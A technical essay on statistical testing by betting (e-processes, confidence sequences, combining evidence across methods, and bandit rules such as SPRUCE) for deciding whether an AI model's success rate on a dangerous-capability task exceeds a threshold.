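An evaluator who doesn't know the success rate can estimate it during the test. They might start as though they had already seen one success in ten trials, and before each new trial bet on a success rate of (1 + successes)/(10 + trials), or bet nothing if that figure is below 2%. After 30 straight failures, they would be betting on 2.5%, with hardly any money at risk. After four successes in 20 trials, they would be betting on 17%. Without the ten imaginary trials, a success on the first trial would give an estimate of 100%, and the evaluator would bet everything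 on the second. Ramdas and Wang show that, under suitable conditions, bets that follow an estimate converging on the true rate grow as fast in the long run as the Kelly bet, but a test may end too early for long-run growth to matter much.

Another approach, which statisticians call a *mixture*, is to split the starting money. The evaluator could put a third on each of the three bets in the table and leave each to grow or shrink by itself. The total is always at least a third of what the best of the three would have made with all the money. At a true rate of 10%, making up a factor of 3 takes about 13 more trials, but the test also works at 5% and 20%.

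The information theorist Thomas Cover took the idea further with *universal portfolios*, which spread the money over a continuous range of bets. In the long run, their growth rate matches that of the best constant bet in hindsight, but in a short test, spreading the money so widely can greatly reduce the winnings. After three successes in 24 trials, the best bet in hindsight, on 12.5%, would have multiplied the starting money by 22.6. The bet on 10% would have multiplied it by 20.9, the three-way split by 14.4, and a portfolio spread evenly over all rates from 2% to 100% by only 3.8, because more than four-fifths of its money went on rates above 20%. An evaluator who thinks rates of 5% to 20% are most likely should put most of the money there.

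The wealth from the best bet in hindsight is not a valid e-process, because the evaluator picks that bet after seeing the results. But a universal portfolio can fall behind it only by a provably limited amount. For tests that switch among several methods, Sandoval and colleagues use a technique they credit to Francesco Orabona and Kwang-Sung Jun. They subtract the largest possible shortfall from the logarithm of the best wealth in hindsight. The exponential of the result is never more than the portfolio's real wealth, so it is an e-process, although no bettor's money follows it exactly.

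### Partial credit

Some evaluations give partial credit, such as a score of 0.3 for completing three steps of a ten-step hacking task. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) shows that the same formula works for any score between 0 and 1, because the argument uses only the expected score. With the stake for 10%, a score of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1 + 4.08 × 0.48, or about 2.96, and a score of 0.02 leaves it unchanged.

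Partial credit can speed up the test. If every attempt scored exactly 0.1, each would multiply the wealth by 1.33, which would bring it to 20 after 11 trials. All-or-nothing scores with the same average take 43 trials on average. For a given stake and average score, wealth always grows slowest under all-or-nothing scoring, because a loss lowers the logarithm of wealth more than a gain of the same size raises it.

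However, the null is now that the *average score*, not the success rate, is at most 2%. A model that always completes only the first of ten steps has an average score of 10% and a success rate of zero. The test would quickly and correctly reject the null, but this would not show that the model can break into networks. Partial credit therefore makes sense if partial progress is itself dangerous, or if the evaluator sets a separate threshold for it.

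### How far above the threshold?

To find out how far the rate exceeds 2%, the evaluator can play the same game against every other candidate rate at once, using the same trials. The candidates against which the wealth has not reached 20 form a *confidence sequence*, a range that is updated after every trial and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at *all* times. (An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only for a single sample size fixed in advance.)

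Suppose the evaluator bets on 10% against every lower candidate rate. After three successes in 24 trials, the wealth has reached 20 against all rates up to 2.03%, so the lower limit is only just above the threshold, as is typical of a test that stops as soon as it can. If the evaluator continues and has 10 successes after 100 trials, the lower limit rises to 4.2%. An ordinary one-sided 95% limit for 10 successes in a fixed 100 trials would be higher, at 5.5%, because it doesn't have to be valid at every moment. Ramdas and colleagues report that confidence sequences tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals.

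To get an upper limit as well, *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* recommends splitting the money between bets that the rate is above each candidate value and bets that it is below. Whether to run the extra trials depends on how the developer will use the estimate. If the developer applies the same safeguards at 3% as at 30%, the evaluator can stop at the first rejection.

### Does the freedom to stop cost power?

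A common objection to e-processes is that their flexibility makes them miss more real effects. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 normally distributed measurements whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations above the null. An ordinary test at the end detects the effect 91% of the time. A likelihood-ratio e-process that allows stopping at any point detects it 79% of the time, even though it is built using the true effect size. If the effect size has to be estimated along the way, without any smoothing, the detection rate falls to 47%.

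The results look less bad in the running case, where a good fixed-size test runs 69 trials and rejects the null if at least four succeed. The evaluator can safely stop at the fourth success, because later trials can't change the verdict. The table compares this test with the e-process that bets on 10%, with a maximum of 100 trials.

| True rate | Fixed test: chance of rejecting | Fixed test, ended at the fourth success: average trials | E-process: chance of rejecting | E-process: average trials |
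|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.0% | 68 | 2.7% | 98 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 | 36% | 80 |
| 10% | 92% | 39 | 92% | 40 |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 20 | over 99.9% | 15 |

At a true success rate of 10%, the two tests have nearly equal power and use nearly the same number of trials on average, though the e-process needs a higher maximum. At 20%, the e-process finishes sooner because two or three early successes can be enough to stop. At 5% or less, the fixed test has more power and uses fewer trials on average. The fixed test is therefore the better choice if the evaluator is sure of getting 69 trials, won't want more, and doesn't expect a very capable model.

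Koning and van Meer argue that allowing a test to stop early need not reduce its power. For any valid fixed-size test, one can calculate after each trial the probability that it would end in a rejection if the null were true from then on. This running probability is anytime-valid, and on the last trial it exactly matches the original test.

Suppose the evaluator has three successes after 60 of the 69 trials when the developer withdraws access. At a rate of 2%, the chance of at least one more success in the remaining nine trials is 17%. According to Koning and van Meer, the evaluator can later run a new test at a 17% significance level, and the whole procedure still has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Dividing the 17% by the original 5% gives an e-value of 3.3. The fixed test was therefore also a strategy of betting on at least four successes by trial 69.

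The drawback appears if the plan turns out to be wrong. If there are still only three successes after trial 69, the running probability is zero and stays there however many more trials are run. The evaluator who bet on 10% then has a wealth of 0.45, which one more success would raise to 2.3. Koning and van Meer are right that a test can be valid at every moment without losing power at its planned sample size. The evaluator loses power by keeping wealth in reserve for trials beyond the planned end, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely those trials are. Ramdas and colleagues accept that a fixed test has more power at its own sample size, but point out that an e-process often needs about as many trials on average, or fewer, to reach the same power.

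### Wald's test and planned looks

The e-process that bets on a single rate uses the same likelihood ratio as Wald's sequential probability ratio test, but Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which it stops and accepts the null. Thresholds of 20 and 0.05 keep each of the test's two error rates at or below 5%. Many software packages use Wald's approximate thresholds, which would be 19 and 0.053 here. Fischer and Ramdas warn that these do not guarantee that each error rate stays at or below 5%.

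The lower limit saves many trials when the capability is missing. In the running case, 36 failures in a row bring the likelihood ratio below 0.05. At a true rate of 2%, Wald's test takes roughly 55 trials on average, while the e-process nearly always uses all its trials. If the limits match the error rates exactly, Wald's test takes the fewest trials on average, at both of the rates it compares, of any test with error rates at least as low.

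But accepting the null in this test means only that a rate of 10% would have been unlikely to produce such results. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 16% chance of failing 36 times in a row. An evaluator could use the lower limit to stop spending money on an unpromising method, but could not use it to report that the rate is below 2%.

The test is also optimal only at the two chosen rates. Ramdas and Wang's coin example tests a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time. When the coin actually landed heads 65% of the time, the test took 76 tosses on average. At 55%, it took 235 on average and detected the bias only about half the time, much like the 280-toss fixed test.

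Tests with planned looks, also called group-sequential designs, suit an evaluator who runs trials in large parallel batches and can't act until a batch finishes. In the drug trial that Sokolova and Sokolov simulated, the planned design had higher power than the e-process, though both used about 140 patients per group on average. That advantage disappeared under continuous monitoring, which is closer to what an evaluator does when long agent runs finish one at a time, with no firm end date.

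## Combining evidence from several methods

An evaluator with three elicitation methods can play the same betting game on each, but has to reach one verdict on the global null hypothesis that no method succeeds more than 2% of the time. They can carry a single pot of money from method to method, so that every trial multiplies the same wealth. They can also split the starting money among the methods, bet each share separately, and add up the shares. Or they can test each method separately and require more evidence from each.

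Suppose bets on plain prompting have multiplied their money by 3, bets on the scaffold by 2 and bets on fine-tuning by 4. A single pot used for all the bets would have grown by the *product* of these factors, 24, which exceeds the 20 needed to reject the null at the 5% level. If the money had instead been split equally among the arms, the total would have grown by their *average*, 3. Testing each arm separately requires a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% limit by the number of arms. Each arm then gets 1.67% and has to multiply its money by 60 instead of 20, and the best arm here has reached only 4.

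### Why the product and the average are valid

If the global null is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1 for every arm, even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose the arm and set the stake. The single pot is therefore a test supermartingale, as in the test of one method, and the evaluator can still reject the global null when the pot reaches 20.

For the average, let Wₙ(a) be the wealth from arm *a* alone after *n* trials, starting at 1. If the next trial uses arm *a*, the expected multiplier is at most 1; otherwise Wₙ(a) stays the same. Each arm's wealth is therefore a test supermartingale, and so is any weighted average of them if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance.

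Both arguments still hold if the evaluator keeps returning to whichever arm has just succeeded, because under the null, the next trial is no more favourable on that arm than on any other.

Sandoval and colleagues state the result for the product as their Proposition 2.6. They imagine that at each step *n*, nature draws an outcome for every arm, (Yₙ(1), …, Yₙ(K)), and that the statistician sees only the outcome of the chosen arm, Aₙ. The proposition makes three assumptions:

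- The vectors of outcomes are independent draws from one distribution P in the global null. Within a vector, the outcomes of different arms may depend on each other.
- Before step *n*, the history Hₙ₋₁ determines a nonnegative betting function fₙ, and E[fₙ(Yₙ(a)) | Hₙ₋₁] ≤ 1 for every arm *a* and every distribution in the null. The history contains all earlier outcomes, even those that the statistician never saw.
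- The history also determines the choice of arm.

Then Mₙ = f₁(Y₁(A₁)) × … × fₙ(Yₙ(Aₙ)) is a test supermartingale, and a test that rejects when Mₙ reaches 1/α has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

In the running case, fₙ(y) = 1 + λₙ(y − 0.02). The proof is one line:

E[Mₙ | Hₙ₋₁] = Mₙ₋₁ × E[fₙ(Yₙ(Aₙ)) | Hₙ₋₁] ≤ Mₙ₋₁

This line uses the bound on fₙ but doesn't assume that the draws are independent. Sandoval and colleagues need independence for their results on how fast the wealth grows. To justify the false-alarm rate, an evaluator has to justify the conditional-mean condition for every arm.

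The product also needs the trials to come one after another. Suppose the evaluator runs two arms at once on the same task, and they always succeed or fail together, each succeeding 2% of the time. With the usual bet on 10%, multiplying both results into the pot gives a factor of 25 with probability 2% and a factor of 0.84 otherwise. The expected factor is 1.33, so the pot grows by a third per round on average even though the null is true. Averaging avoids this problem because, as Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values*, an average of e-values is an e-value however strongly they depend on each other. Ramdas and Wang add that when nothing is known about the dependence, every merging rule that can't be improved on is a weighted average, possibly with some of the money left unbet.

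### One good arm among three

Suppose fine-tuning succeeds 10% of the time and the other two methods exactly 2%. The evaluator runs the three in rotation and always bets on 10%. The logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.084 in each fine-tuning trial, as before, and falls by 0.051 in each trial of the other two. Over a round of three trials, it changes by 0.084 − 0.051 − 0.051 = −0.018, or about −0.006 per trial. The wealth therefore tends to shrink, and the evaluator may never detect a capability at five times the threshold. If the two weak methods never succeed, the average loss in log wealth grows to 0.029 per trial.

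In an average, the weak arms can lose only their own shares. Once those are nearly gone, the wealth from fine-tuning has to reach 60 for the average to reach 20. That takes about log 60/0.084, or 49, fine-tuning trials and 146 trials in all. (As in the test of a single method, the last success usually overshoots, which adds about seven fine-tuning trials on average.)

The product does much better than the average when several methods work. The table uses the same approximation and, for the average, assumes that the working methods do equally well. If some did better than others by chance, an evaluation using the average would stop sooner.

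| Arms at 10% (the rest at 2%) | Product: growth per trial | Product: trials to reach 20 | Equal average: trials to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.006 | no growth | 146 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 77 | 121 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 36 | 107 |

With fine-tuning alone, the test would take about 36 trials. Using the average takes 110 more when only one method is good. Of these, 13 are extra fine-tuning trials needed to reach the higher target. The other 97 go to the two weak methods, and avoiding them depends on which method the evaluator runs next.

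The number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the target, so the choice of weights has a fairly small effect. An evaluator who suspects that fine-tuning will work best could give it half the starting money. That half would then have to grow 40-fold, which takes 44 trials on that arm instead of the 49 needed with equal shares. If the scaffold turns out to be the good arm instead, its quarter share has to grow 80-fold, which takes 52 trials. Even with 150 arms, one for each combination of three methods and 50 tasks, the good arm needs only about 95 trials, but running all 150 in rotation until then would take more than 14,000 trials in total.

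A Bonferroni test rejects when one arm's wealth reaches 60. The three wealths then add up to at least 60, so their equal average has reached 20 too. The average therefore never takes longer than Bonferroni to reject the global null. Cho, Gan and Kallus (2024), in *Peeking with PEAK*, average across data streams for this reason. Their method needed up to 85% fewer samples than existing stopping rules in problems where the aim was to identify good arms.

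### Learning the bets

The product shrinks because the evaluator keeps betting on a 10% success rate for arms that show no sign of succeeding that often. The evaluator could instead estimate each arm's rate from its own results and bet on that estimate, as in the test of a single method. The wealth of an arm that never succeeds then falls to 0.41 after 40 failures and stays there, because the estimated rate has dropped to 2% and the evaluator stops betting on the arm. Under the fixed bet, its wealth would have been 0.03 and still falling. Two arms that stop at 0.41 would reduce the product to about 0.17 of what it would otherwise be, and fine-tuning can make that up in about 21 trials at its full growth rate.

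An arm at exactly 2% is more of a problem, because its occasional successes prompt new bets. Universal portfolios limit the damage. Sandoval and colleagues use a bound that guarantees an arm's wealth after *n* trials is at least that of its best constant bet in hindsight, divided by 2√(n + 1). That best bet never loses money, since it can be zero, so a weak arm with 100 trials can divide the product by at most about 20. This divisor grows only with the square root of *n*, while the wealth from fine-tuning grows exponentially. In the long run, the logarithm of the product in rotation grows by a third of 0.084, or 0.028, per trial.

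An evaluator with a week of access may not have time to run enough trials for long-run results to apply. If every arm bears the full loss from learning its bets, the product takes about 450 trials to reach 20, compared with about 250 for an equal average that learns its bets in the same way. In simulations by Sandoval and colleagues, rotation with learned bets also produced positive but near-zero growth.

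With many arms, learning the bets may not be enough. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, simulated 250 data streams, learned a bet for each, and looked at all of them at every step. When only a few streams violated the null, the product had not rejected it after 1,000 steps, while the average and Bonferroni tests did best. When 30% did, all the tests took roughly 140 to 200 steps. When 75% did, the product was the fastest and typically needed at most 50 steps. They found a similar pattern when they checked a medical image classifier for biased predictions on ten groups of images. The product was faster than the average when eight groups were biased, but slower after they corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy.

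Since nobody knows in advance how many arms are good, Bharti and colleagues propose a "balanced" test that puts half the initial stake on the average and half on the product. In the running case with fixed bets, this raises the number of trials from 146 to about 170 when one arm is good. When all three are good, the balanced test takes about 44 trials, compared with 36 for the product and 107 for the average. The possible saving over the average is larger than the number of added trials, but the evaluator has to choose the balanced test beforehand. They can't run both calculations and report whichever is larger, because the larger of two e-processes is generally not an e-process. For three methods of very different strength, an equal average with perhaps some of the stake on the product seems the sensible default.

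### Adding a method midway

Someone may think of a better scaffold halfway through the test. If the evaluator worded the global null from the start to cover methods added later, they only need betting capital to add the new scaffold.

One solution is to reserve a share for methods added later. If an evaluator reserves one of four equal shares, that share stays at its starting value until a new method uses it. Fine-tuning then has to reach a wealth of 79 instead of 60 for the average to reach 20, which takes about three more fine-tuning trials. An evaluator who expects to add several methods can give each one half of the remaining reserve, so the reserve never runs out.

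Without a reserve, the evaluator can move current wealth into the new method. Vovk and Wang describe the product this way, as a series of bets in which the gambler stakes everything won so far on the next one. If the total is 8 when the new scaffold arrives, its bets need to multiply the total by only 2.5, which takes about 11 trials at a true rate of 10%. If the total has fallen to 0.2, they need to multiply it by 100, which takes about 55 trials. The evaluator may also move only part of the money. Such transfers are valid at any time if they depend only on past results and leave the total unchanged.

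Starting with three equal shares and then averaging over four once the new method arrives would be a mistake, because it can increase the evidence without a new trial. For example, if the three-way average has fallen to 0.2, adding a fourth share with a starting wealth of 1 doubles the average to 0.4.

### When teams see different information

Two teams may test different methods and later want to pool their evidence. Each team's wealth is a valid e-process with respect to that team's *filtration*, the growing record of what it knows. Choe and Ramdas (2025) show in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that e-processes built on different filtrations can't simply be averaged, because one may stop being valid when someone with more information decides when to stop.

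Suppose a prompting team and a scaffold team work through the same randomly ordered list of tasks. Plain prompting succeeds on 4% of attempts at half the tasks and never on the others, so its overall rate is 2%. The prompting team doesn't know which tasks are which, and its bets are fair given what it knows. But the scaffold team is one task ahead, and its transcripts show whether prompting can succeed on the prompting team's next task. A manager who reads both records could stop the test if it can't and allow one more trial if it can. In that trial, the expected multiplier for the bet on 10% is 1.08. Averaged over both kinds of task, the prompting team's wealth grows by 4%, even though the null is true and the bets are unchanged.

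Choe and Ramdas demonstrate the problem with a test of whether a series of zeros and ones is random. One of their e-processes uses only certain summaries of the data. They generated truly random series and stopped each at the first run of five zeros, an event that can't be detected from those summaries. Over 10,000 repetitions, the e-process averaged 1.33 when stopped, whereas a valid e-process averages at most 1.

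Their remedy is an *adjuster*, a formula that converts the highest wealth so far, *e*, into a smaller number that stays valid under the fuller information. One they recommend is (e − 1 − log e)/(log e)², which converts a peak of 60 to 3.3 and a peak of about 950 to 20. The evaluator can then average the adjusted processes using weights fixed in advance. Choe and Ramdas also prove that, in a formal sense, some such adjustment is necessary.

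Here the Bonferroni test has an advantage. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches a given level, so extra information about when to stop can't raise that chance. Three teams can each test against a limit of 60, without an adjuster, and report a rejection if any of them reaches it. This works only if the extra information affects nothing except when a team stops. If the manager uses it to skip hopeless tasks and continue with the promising ones, the success rate itself changes and the guarantee is lost. Drawing a fresh random task for every trial avoids both problems, because one team's records then give no information about another team's next task.

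### Naming the method that works

Rejecting the global null does not show which method worked. Three arms with a wealth of 3 each give a product of 27, although none provides much evidence by itself. The developer will want to know which method worked, because different methods call for different safeguards.

To attribute a result to a particular method, the evaluator needs a separate ledger for each arm, recording only the wealth from that arm's trials. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that each ledger is an e-process for that arm's own null, however the evaluator chooses the next arm. The argument is the same as the one above for the shares of an average, which does not assume that the other arms' nulls are true.

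A ledger of 20 would be enough if the evaluator had decided in advance to make a claim only about fine-tuning. But if they name whichever of the three methods has a ledger that reaches 20, the chance of wrongly naming a method can be as high as 15%. That chance is between 8% and 9% with the fixed bet on 10%, independent trials and true rates of exactly 2%.

The chance of naming even one method wrongly is the *familywise error rate*. Requiring a ledger of 60 keeps it below 5%, and Vovk and Wang give a rule that is at least as powerful. For each method, the evaluator looks at its ledger alone and at its average with every possible group of the other ledgers, and names the method if the lowest of these figures is at least 20. The average ledger of all the methods whose nulls are true is an e-process, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This average is among the figures checked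 for any method whose null is true, so the evaluator can't wrongly name a method unless the average has reached 20.

Suppose the e-process for fine-tuning is at 60 and the other two are at 0.1. The lowest average over any group of methods that includes fine-tuning is the average of all three, 20.07, so the evaluator can name fine-tuning as soon as they reject the global null. Now suppose plain prompting is at 1 and the other two are at 30 each. The average of all three is 20.3, which rejects the global null, but plain prompting averages only 15.5 with either the scaffold or fine-tuning, which is too low to reject. The evaluator can report that some method works but can't yet say which.

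Vovk and Wang also give a product version, which multiplies each ledger by all the ledgers below 1. It would be a poor choice here. After 49 trials each, two arms at 2% typically have ledgers of about 0.08 each, and multiplying by both would reduce a fine-tuning ledger of 60 to about 0.4.

An evaluator can be more lenient and limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of the named methods that are named wrongly (counted as zero if none are named). Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, separate the choice of which method to run from the rule for naming methods. Under their rule, called e-BH, the evaluator finds the largest *k* for which *k* of the *K* methods each have a ledger of at least K/(kα), and names those *k* methods. With three methods and a 5% limit, naming one requires a ledger of 60, naming two requires 30 each, and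 naming three requires 20 each. In the example with ledgers of 1, 30 and 30, the evaluator can therefore name both the scaffold and fine-tuning.

The guarantee holds for any way of choosing arms, any stopping rule, and any dependence between the arms' results. The corresponding method for p-values may need a correction when the results are dependent, which for three arms would reduce the 5% level to 2.7%.

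The drawback of the false discovery rate is that a wrongly named method counts for less when the list also contains correct ones. The familywise limit is more suitable if each name triggers its own costly safeguard. The false discovery rate makes more sense when the evaluator has 150 combinations of method and task and wants a shortlist for closer study. Naming ten of them requires a ledger of at least 300 for each, while naming only one requires a ledger of at least 3,000. Under either limit, leaving a method off the list does not show that its rate is below 2%, which would require bets in the opposite direction.

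With e-BH, further trials can also force the evaluator to withdraw a method they have already named. If they have named the scaffold and fine-tuning with both ledgers at 30, one more failed fine-tuning trial reduces the fine-tuning ledger to 27.6. The two methods no longer both reach 30, and neither reaches 60, so the evaluator has to withdraw both. Lin and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the evaluator stops running each method once they have named it. If the evaluator wants more fine-tuning trials to estimate the method's success rate, they can get the same protection by placing no bets on those trials, which leaves the fine-tuning ledger at 30.

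## Deciding which method gets the next run

If only fine-tuning works, an evaluator who rotates through all three methods wastes most of the trials on the other two. But the evaluator can learn which method works only by running trials. This is a *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Playing the machine that has paid best so far uses what the gambler knows, but another machine might be better.

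A poor choice of method wastes time and money, and the evaluator may run out of budget before detecting the capability. But it can't push the probability of a false alarm above the set limit when the global null is true, as long as the evaluator chooses the method for each run before seeing any of that run's results. Starting three runs, watching them for an hour and recording only the most promising one would break this guarantee.

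### Evidence as the reward

The reward in this bandit problem is the growth rate of the evidence, rather than the money a machine pays out as in an ordinary one. If all methods have yes/no scores and the same threshold and cost, the method with the highest success rate also has the highest growth rate, so the evaluator can look for either.

With partial credit, the method with the higher average score may not be the one whose wealth grows fastest. Suppose one method scores 0.05 on every trial, while another scores 1 on a tenth of its trials and 0 on the rest. The second has twice the average score, but with the usual bet on 10%, it takes 43 trials on average to reach a wealth of 20. With the same bet, the first multiplies its wealth by 1.12 on every trial and reaches 20 after 26 trials. With the highest permitted stake, the first would need only four.

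The growth rate is also harder to observe than a payout. A trial yields only a score, and how much evidence that score provides depends on the bet. The best bet depends on the method's success rate, which the evaluator is still estimating. The evaluator therefore has to learn how to bet on each method while learning which method to run.

### The SPRUCE algorithm

Sandoval and colleagues designed an algorithm for this problem called SPRUCE ("Sublinear Portfolio Regret Upper Confidence Estimation"). They suggest evaluating language models as one use, with prompts or whole models as the arms. SPRUCE is a type of *upper confidence bound* rule. The evaluator works out the highest growth rate each arm could plausibly have, then runs the arm with the highest figure. An arm may be chosen because it has done well or because it has had too few trials to pin down its growth rate.

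The procedure has five steps:

1. Run each arm once.
2. For each arm *a*, find the constant bet that would have made the most money on its past trials, and compute the average growth Ĝₐ it would have produced. With yes/no scores, this is the Kelly growth rate at the observed share of successes, or zero if that share is 2% or less.
3. Add a bonus for uncertainty to get the upper bound Uₐ.
4. Run the arm with the highest Uₐ.
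5. Update the wealth, and stop if it reaches 20. Otherwise return to step 2.

The upper bound is

Uₐ = Ĝₐ + √(8*b*γL/Nₐ) + 4γL/Nₐ + Rₐ/Nₐ

Here Nₐ is the number of trials arm *a* has had, L is log(ζ*n* + 1) at step *n*, and Rₐ is ½ log(Nₐ + 1) + log 2. The first two parts of the bonus allow for luck, and the last allows for the bet still being learned. The constant *b* = 1/p₀ is the largest factor by which one trial can multiply the wealth, and it equals 50 in the running example. The evaluator chooses the exploration settings γ > 2 and ζ > 0. Raising either increases exploration.

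For the wealth in step 5, the evaluator can run a separate universal portfolio on each arm and multiply the resulting wealths. An easier computation is to take each arm's best wealth in hindsight, reduce it by its largest possible shortfall (Rₐ on the logarithmic scale), and multiply the reduced wealths.

### Why it works in the long run

An evaluator can lose growth by betting badly on an arm or by running the wrong one. *Portfolio regret* measures the first loss as the gap, in log wealth, between the best constant bet in hindsight and the bets made on that arm. With a universal portfolio, it never exceeds Rₐ, whatever the results. *Allocation regret* measures the second loss as the growth lost by running weaker arms, calculated as if every bet had been perfect. If fine-tuning has a growth rate of 0.084 and the other two arms have zero, rotating among the three loses an average of 0.056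 per trial for as long as it continues. Under SPRUCE, the expected number of trials on a weaker arm grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

Sandoval and colleagues prove that if both regrets grow more slowly than the number of trials, the average growth per trial converges to *g*\*, the growth rate of the best bet on the best arm. They call this *multi-armed log-optimality*. No betting strategy in a broad class has a higher long-run growth rate, even one that could see how every arm would have done on every past trial.

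They also prove that, for every α, the expected number of trials is at least log(1/α)/*g*\*, or about 36 in the running case. This is because the logarithm of the wealth must be at least log(1/α) when the test stops, and no choice of arms and bets can raise it by more than *g*\* per trial on average. SPRUCE matches this lower limit only as α approaches zero, in the sense that the ratio of its expected number of trials to log(1/α) approaches 1/*g*\*.

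In a simulated test of whether any version of a treatment helped, with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, SPRUCE needed on average about 44% as many trials as rotating through the versions or choosing one at random for each trial.

### What happens with a few dozen runs

That saving may not carry over to a 2% threshold. In the treatment problem, *b* is one divided by the share of patients who get the treatment, so *b* is 2 if half of them do. In the running case *b* is 50, which makes the main part of the bonus five times as large.

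Suppose each of the three arms has had 12 trials. Even with γ at its minimum and ζ at 1, the bonus is about 18 for every arm, while fine-tuning's true growth rate is 0.084. The bonus far outweighs anything the evaluator could have learned, so SPRUCE behaves almost exactly like rotation. After 300 trials in total, fine-tuning would have had only about two more than each of the other arms. It would take roughly half a million for fine-tuning to have had twice as many as either of them.

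The wealth calculation has a similar problem. After 12 trials on each arm, the version that subtracts the largest possible shortfall divides the product by about 375. If the other two methods' success rates haven't exceeded 2%, the evaluator can reject only if fine-tuning has succeeded at least five times in 12 trials. If fine-tuning's true success rate is 10%, the chance of five or more successes is under half a percent.

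None of this contradicts the theorems, which apply in the limit of extremely strict evidence requirements. The evaluator can also shrink the bonus by choosing a tiny ζ. The limit results and the false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the bound on wasted trials contains a factor of ζ^(−γ), so it would become too large to be useful.

Yes/no scores allow a simpler bonus. After 12 straight failures, the ordinary one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 22%, which corresponds to a growth rate of 0.35. That is still a large bonus for an arm with so few runs, but it is a fiftieth of SPRUCE's figure. The evaluator can use these limits to pick the arm and track the evidence with the equal average of fixed bets described earlier. The proofs of optimality no longer apply, but they guaranteed little for a budget of 36 or 100 runs.

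### Other ways to choose

Some rules explore at random instead of computing a bonus. In *Active Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting on Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Hsu and Shekhar (2025) study a website that compares two versions of its recommendations across several groups of users. The website can observe one group at each step, and the goal is to find out whether the versions differ for any group. For each group, the test learns a scoring function that best separates the two versions. The reward changes as this function changes, and Hsu and Shekhar note that standard upper-confidence methods don't directly apply.

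At step *t*, their rule picks a group at random with probability ε(*t*) = min(1, *C*/*t*), and otherwise picks the group with the largest average difference so far. Random picks become rarer but never stop. The false-alarm guarantee holds under any rule for picking groups. They also prove that the test eventually detects a real difference if one group is strictly the most informative. If the website also knows a minimum for the gap between that group and the next, they can bound the expected time to rejection.

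The proof requires a very large *C*. With three groups, *C* must be at least about 10,400 even if the gap is as wide as possible, so the rule would choose purely at random for that many steps. If the gap were 0.08, the difference between success rates of 10% and 2%, the random phase would last 1.2 million steps. An evaluator could use a much smaller *C* without affecting false alarms, but would then be relying on simulation instead of the proof to show that the rule works.

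*Demonstration Experiments* (Imbens, Masoero and colleagues, 2026) chooses arms by their *signal-to-noise ratio*, the amount by which an arm's average exceeds the threshold, divided by the arm's standard deviation. For small effects, the growth rate of a well-chosen bet is about half the square of this ratio, so the approach is similar to SPRUCE. The paper's algorithm, SN-UCB, runs each arm twice and then picks the arm with the highest upper bound on the ratio.

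In a simulation with ten arms and 250 trials in total, the arms with higher averages also had much noisier results, so the arm with the highest average was the least informative. At one effect size, SN-UCB detected the effect about 75% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard bandit rule for finding the highest average and 26% for equal allocation. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, at least when the arms differ greatly in noise.

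However, the test that achieved these figures pools results from all arms and isn't valid if the evaluator stops early. Imbens and colleagues offer a second test, based on the best single arm, that allows early stopping. Its false-alarm limit is only approximate because it treats averages as normally distributed. In simulations with a 5% limit, one version raised false alarms 9.3% of the time with 20 arms and 500 trials, while another stayed at or below 6%. The approximation would be worse when successes are rare. An arm with a 2% success rate has less than one success in 36 trials on average, and an arm with no successes has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so its ratio can't be computed. Exact e-processes don't rely on this approximation, so they are safer for the running case.

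### When runs cost different amounts

A method with a lower success rate can be the less expensive way to reject the null. A long agent run may cost $10, while a plain prompt costs $0.50. If the agent scaffold succeeds 10% of the time, the evaluator needs about 36 runs, or $355, to reject the null. If prompting succeeds 5% of the time, the evaluator needs about 184 runs with a well-chosen bet, or $92.

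To get a general rule, let *g*ₐ be the growth rate of arm *a* under its best bet and *c*ₐ the cost of one trial. Each dollar spent on that arm raises the logarithm of the wealth by *g*ₐ/*c*ₐ on average. Since the logarithm must reach log(1/α), the expected cost of the test is at least

log(1/α) / max(*g*ₐ/*c*ₐ)

where the maximum is over all the arms. Running only the arm with the highest growth per dollar comes close to this minimum. The rule is an inference. Sandoval and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for the number of trials and treat all trials as equally expensive, and the step from trials to dollars uses the same argument. Hsu and Shekhar mention budget constraints only as a possible extension of their rule.

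| True success rate | Trials to reach 20 | Cost at $0.50 a run | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,350 | $680 | $13,500 |
| 5% | 184 | $92 | $1,840 |
| 10% | 36 | $18 | $355 |
| 20% | 10 | $5 | $100 |

Prompting with a 5% success rate is slightly cheaper than the scaffold with a 20% success rate. But the required number of trials rises steeply as the success rate approaches the threshold. If the scaffold succeeds 10% of the time, prompting is the cheaper way to reject the null only if its success rate is above about 3.4%. Prompting also depends more on a good bet. If its true rate is 5%, an evaluator who bets on 10% makes no progress, however many trials they buy. Splitting the betting money equally among bets on 5%, 10% and 20% raises the cost of the prompting test from $92 to at most about $126.

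Before testing, the evaluator knows each method's cost but not its growth rate, so they can divide an optimistic estimate of the growth rate by the cost. After 12 failures in 12 scaffold runs, the optimistic growth rate is 0.35, or 0.035 per dollar. Suppose prompting has had two successes in 60 runs. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 10%, which gives an optimistic growth rate of 0.17 per dollar, so the next run should go to prompting.

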